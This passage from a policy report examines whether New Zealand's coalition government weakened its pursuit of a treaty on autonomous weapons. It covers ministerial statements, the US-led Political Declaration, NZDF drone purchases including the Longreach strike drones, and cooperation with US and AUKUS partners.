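McClay's known remarks are the two statements already described, both made in response to criticism. He defended pausing the working group in the first and, after Walsh's criticism, insisted in the second that "New Zealand's voice is clear". He did not explain in either statement why a treaty matters or what New Zealand would do next to get one. Unlike Twyford as minister, McClay does not seem to have promoted the policy through speeches and meetings.

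A web search found no public remark by Winston Peters on autonomous weapons systems since he returned as foreign minister in 2023, though he may have made one in Parliament or in a hard-to-trace interview. His office confirmed in its reply to Harvey that he held papers on the subject, but that doesn't show what he thought of them.

Peters had shown little enthusiasm earlier. In May 2019, when he was minister for disarmament, the campaigner Mary Wareham said he should lead New Zealand's campaign against killer robots. RNZ (2019) put this to him, and he asked why its reporter was "being used as a conduit" when nobody had yet asked him directly. He was objecting to how the request reached him, so the exchange is weak evidence about the policy itself.

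Peters's speech of 21 September 2026 to the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs is evidence about disarmament in general. News Wire's *Peters says NZ recognition of Palestine is inevitable* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting, reports that he acknowledged that the nuclear-free policy had strengthened national identity but said that "costs did occur", without naming them. He preferred "quiet diplomacy" to megaphone diplomacy, and complained that the left and much of the media counted New Zealand as independent only when it disagreed with Washington.

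A minister with these views is unlikely to campaign loudly for a treaty that the United States opposes, which may partly explain his silence on AWS. But the speech is a poor guide to what the government did about these weapons, since New Zealand put its name to the treaty proposal within about three weeks of the speech. Peters also complained of "perennial under investment in our diplomatic network", which fits MFAT's reason for pausing the working group better than McClay's reason.

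## Defence cooperation and voluntary rules: did the emphasis change?

The coalition has worked closely with American and Australian forces and has endorsed a voluntary, US-led declaration on military AI. Critics suspect that these steps weakened its pursuit of the treaty, while the government treats them as part of the policy. On diplomacy, the record mostly supports the government. The evidence on defence purchases is less clear, because in November 2026 the Defence Force described a planned strike drone as autonomous, four months after the defence minister had said the opposite.

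### Interoperability in 2021 and in 2024

Phil Twyford's release in Inside Government shows that interoperability, the ability of New Zealand's forces to operate with those of its partners, was part of the policy from the day Labour announced it. RNZ later reported that Cabinet had attached caveats so that the Defence Force could work with American and Australian advances in AI. The word "interoperability" does not appear in the minute of the decision, but Cabinet had little need to write in an exemption because it placed no limits on New Zealand's own forces or its partners.

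Three months before that decision, Jeremy Moses, Geoffrey Ford and Sian Troath of the University of Canterbury named sensitivity to military allies as a major obstacle in an article for RNZ (2021). They argued that if New Zealand led a movement to regulate or ban autonomous weapon systems (AWS), it might lose its place in joint exercises where partners tested them. They doubted that the foreign affairs and defence ministries would risk this when New Zealand was already under pressure to take a stronger stand against China. They also saw a commercial obstacle, because New Zealand firms and researchers work on computer vision, robotics and swarming, which other countries could use in weapons.

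The academics were too pessimistic about Cabinet, which adopted the treaty goal that November. Partners have not shut New Zealand out either, since its soldiers joined a large US Army experiment in 2025 while its diplomats were still asking for binding rules. This doesn't quite refute the academics, because they were writing about a country that led the movement, and New Zealand mostly has not.

In January 2024 officials put the security interest to the new ministers more directly, writing that New Zealand needed to preserve access to technology important for national security and "interoperability with security partners", according to RNZ. They said AI offered speed, efficiency, accuracy and better battlefield awareness, but needed human oversight so that forces distinguished civilians from military targets, kept civilian harm proportionate and held people to account for violations.

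In 2021 Cabinet wanted new rules partly so that states could gain the military benefits of AWS. In 2024 officials were more concerned with keeping hold of the technology, which was at least a change of tone. RNZ quoted too little of their briefing to show how much weight each point carried. The government reconfirmed the treaty goal that same month, so the security argument did not replace that goal.

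### The Political Declaration and the dispute over interim steps

In early 2024, New Zealand endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States had launched the year before. States that endorse it accept that they should review military AI for compliance with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train the people who operate the systems, test the systems properly, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers all military AI, from logistics to weapons.

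The Declaration is not legally binding because it is a statement of political intent. States endorse it rather than ratify it, its measures are things they "should" do, and no court or inspector enforces them. It prohibits no weapon, so a state could follow every measure and still oppose the ban New Zealand wants.

In 2021, the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned that states keen on autonomous weapons would use voluntary rules to delay a treaty, but Twyford thought interim steps could help bring one about. MFAT still shares Twyford's view and calls voluntary rules "interim measures" on the way to binding ones.

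The campaigners were largely right about the United States, which in November 2026 proposed a non-binding instrument instead of a treaty. The Declaration's sponsor therefore does not treat voluntary rules as a path to binding ones, and there is no sign that the Declaration has brought any opponent of a treaty closer to accepting one. MFAT's description is best read as New Zealand's reason for signing, since as a prediction it has not yet come true.

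But the Declaration did not delay New Zealand itself. In a statement its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade published soon after the endorsement, the diplomat Nicholas Clutterbuck told the Geneva talks that the country still wanted a "new, specific prohibition". In October 2026, New Zealand helped propose treaty negotiations.

New Zealand was more selective about other voluntary texts and endorsed none from the REAIM summits. The United States endorsed the first two, so a wish to please Washington does not explain why New Zealand did not.

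The April 2025 submission to the UN on military AI looks more like a retreat at first. MFAT wrote that the Defence Force "intends to pursue the opportunities presented by AI" to improve its operations and stay interoperable with partners. The submission's list of AI's advantages matches the one in the January 2024 briefing almost word for word. MFAT supported developing norms and did not ask for a treaty on military AI.

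The UN had asked about military AI as a whole, however, and for weapons MFAT referred readers to its 2024 submission, which calls for binding rules. MFAT also insisted on meaningful human control over nuclear weapons until states eliminate them, and stated that the existing bans on biological and chemical weapons cover those developed with AI. Still, MFAT did not repeat that New Zealand wanted a treaty on AWS, though this would have taken only one sentence.

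### Weapons, AI and drones in service

The two-tier approach applies only to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and would ban only those that cannot comply with the laws of war. In 2021 Cabinet ministers noted that some "existing acceptable systems" had a degree of autonomy.

In a June 2025 reply to an information request, the New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF, 2025) said it had one such system, the Phalanx. This radar-guided gun shoots down incoming missiles at close range and has been on some navy ships for decades. It would fall into the regulated tier because it has a narrow task, it fires at objects close to the ship, and the crew decides when to switch it on.

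In the same reply, the NZDF wrote that it did not use AI operationally. It said it was only testing AI tools for research, in data processing, sensor processing and modelling, and so had no broad policy on AI. This is hard to reconcile with RNZ's May 2024 report that the NZDF used AI to launch decoys automatically against torpedoes and missiles. The most likely explanation is that the NZDF and RNZ define AI differently, since software that launches decoys according to fixed rules may count as AI or as ordinary automation. Decoys mislead an incoming weapon and attack nobody, so they don't conflict with the two-tier approach either way. But a force without a settled definition of AI would find it harder to show that it was complying with controls on autonomy.

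The drones bought so far raise no conflict either. RNZ's *NZ defence officials began pitching the benefits of joining AUKUS months ago* (2024) describes a deal for 50 to 75 drones of three types, for reconnaissance, surveillance, tracking and targeting. They include 18 to 30 Vector drones, which help artillery gunners find targets to fire on. RNZ reported the deal on 1 February 2024, two months after the coalition took office, so much of the work on it was probably done under Labour. Majumdar notes in *Special Report* that New Zealand also acquired two Bluebottles, uncrewed surface vessels made by the Australian firm Ocius, in March 2025.

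In April 2025 the government published its Defence Capability Plan, which sets out $12 billion of commitments over four years, including "enhanced strike" and "uncrewed autonomous systems". Judith Collins, then defence minister, said the following month that the short- to medium-term focus would be surveillance, with long-range drones and uncrewed vessels to watch New Zealand's waters. The notes released with the New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *Speech by the Minister of Defence and Minister for Space* (2025) include a prepared answer on "killer drones", defined as lethal autonomous weapons, stating that there was "no intention for New Zealand to purchase this capability".

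Collins had earlier declined to rule out using lethal drones against enemy soldiers, according to RNZ's *Defence spoke to tech company behind US-Mexico border security towers* (2025). That is compatible with the prepared answer, because a person can still choose each of a lethal drone's targets. The prepared answer went further than the 2021 policy, which never ruled out buying AWS. But it only stated an intention, which a later minister could drop without changing any law.

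### The strike drones of Project Longreach

On 29 July 2026 Chris Penk, who had succeeded Collins, began the process of buying long-range drones that fly to a target and explode. New Zealand Government's *Defence Force to modernise with strike drones* (2026) describes them as "human-operated, non-autonomous systems" and a cheaper alternative to missiles. The plan had set aside between $100 million and $300 million. Such drones would fall outside the AWS policy.

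By late November the NZDF was calling the drones autonomous. News Wire's *New Zealand Defence Force plans to have kamikaze drones in service* (2026), an AI-written summary of an RNZ report, gives details from an industry briefing and tender documents. The NZDF wanted drones that a crew of no more than three could launch from a truck, and it wanted to be able to strike with many at once. It planned a contest between shortlisted models in April 2027 and hoped to have the drones in service by October 2027. When RNZ asked about the change of wording, the NZDF said decisions on the use of force "would remain under human direction and control".

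That answer doesn't settle whether the drone is an AWS. "Autonomous" may only mean that the drone steers itself to a target that a person picked before launch, as a cruise missile does, in which case it is not an AWS. It may also mean that the drone searches an area and selects what to hit, which would make it an AWS as Cabinet understood the term. The NZDF could claim human direction in both cases, since a person decides to launch.

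If the drones choose their own targets, the purchase would contradict what Penk and Collins said, but not necessarily the two-tier approach. A drone that attacks only warships in a small area of open sea might be predictable enough for the regulated tier, while one that hunts for vehicles near a town might belong in the prohibited tier. The tier would also depend on how long the drone searched and whether the crew could call it back. Three people would struggle to supervise a large salvo closely, so mass strikes would make "sufficient human control" harder to achieve.

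The government has not approved a purchase, and whoever takes office after the coalition talks will decide. A contract clause requiring a person to select every target would be the clearest way to settle the matter.

### Targeting with American forces

The NZDF's briefing pictured the strike drones connected to a US command system that several American partners, including New Zealand, use. RNZ asked whether New Zealand would keep sovereign control of the weapons. According to News Wire, the NZDF did not answer directly, but said any use would be subject to government direction, New Zealand law and international obligations.

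New Zealand had already practised this kind of cooperation in Project Convergence, a series of US Army experiments that link sensors, command networks and weapons across services and countries. In March 2025, RNZ reported that the NZDF was helping the Americans test AI targeting from satellites. In September, NZDF (2025) released a list of internal reports, including one on the role of 16 Field Regiment, an artillery unit, in the project's fifth round. The list also covers Project Overmatch, a related US Navy effort, and a meeting on American joint command networks on 13 and 14 November 2023, two weeks before the coalition took office. The coalition therefore continued or expanded cooperation that had already begun.

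None of this breaches the two-tier approach as long as AI proposes targets and a person decides whether to attack. It would conflict with that approach if New Zealand soldiers passed target data to a partner's weapon of the kind New Zealand wants to ban. Asked what safeguards kept the country's information away from lethal autonomous weapons, the NZDF replied that New Zealand forces used American networks on joint operations, that the United States governed partners' access to them, and that "national policy caveats" guided its personnel. The NZDF keeps those caveats secret for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover autonomous weapons.

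The NZDF's answers about its meetings also cover less than they appear to. In August 2025 it told a requester that it had held no meetings that year on surveillance and autonomous weapons under four Five Eyes bodies, including the Air Force Interoperability Council (NZDF, 2025). But its September list shows that the council discussed joint command networks from 28 April to 1 May. Both answers can be true if command networks count as neither surveillance nor weapons, although they carry information from surveillance systems to weapons.

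### AUKUS Pillar Two and the longer view

AUKUS is a security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first part supplies Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under the second, Pillar Two, the members develop and share eight kinds of military technology, including AI and autonomy. RNZ reported that this work includes autonomous weapons. In April 2023 the three members tested drone swarms that used AI to detect and track military targets.

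New Zealand's interest in Pillar Two also predates the coalition. Officials briefed Labour ministers on the possible benefits shortly before the 2023 election. Collins was more open about it, telling Australian media in early 2024 that New Zealand's interest was "not a secret". The Australian Department of Defence's *Joint statement on Australia-New Zealand Ministerial Consultations (ANZMIN) 2024* (2024) records that on 1 February the two countries' ministers agreed that AUKUS made "a positive contribution" to regional peace and security.

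New Zealand has nevertheless not joined AUKUS Pillar Two. In October 2024 officials were still "exploring" the idea and could not advise Cabinet until they knew which technologies were involved, according to RNZ (2024), although the NZDF's science unit had held more than 30 meetings with the three members that year. Membership would conflict with the two-tier approach only if New Zealand helped to develop a weapon that its users could not control, since Pillar Two also covers areas such as quantum technology and cyber defence.

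Defence officials expect the pressure to grow. In February 2026 the defence ministry gave Parliament a briefing on military technology beyond 2035. The briefing does not recommend particular purchases (New Zealand Ministry of Defence, *Insights briefing presented to Parliament*, 2026). According to RNZ's *'Machines will play an increasing role in targeting'* (2026), the officials expected algorithms to find and rank targets while people verified and authorised them, and thought that fast targeting shared with partners would be "non-negotiable" for interoperability. A weapon that waits for a person's authorisation is not an autonomous weapon system, but a person who approves a machine's choices at speed may have little control over them.

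The officials accepted more independent machine decisions only where these were lawful and "ethically and operationally sensible". They also foresaw difficult trade-offs if partners began to depart from international norms. The United States already opposes the binding rules New Zealand wants, but New Zealand has not yet had to choose between those rules and working with American forces.
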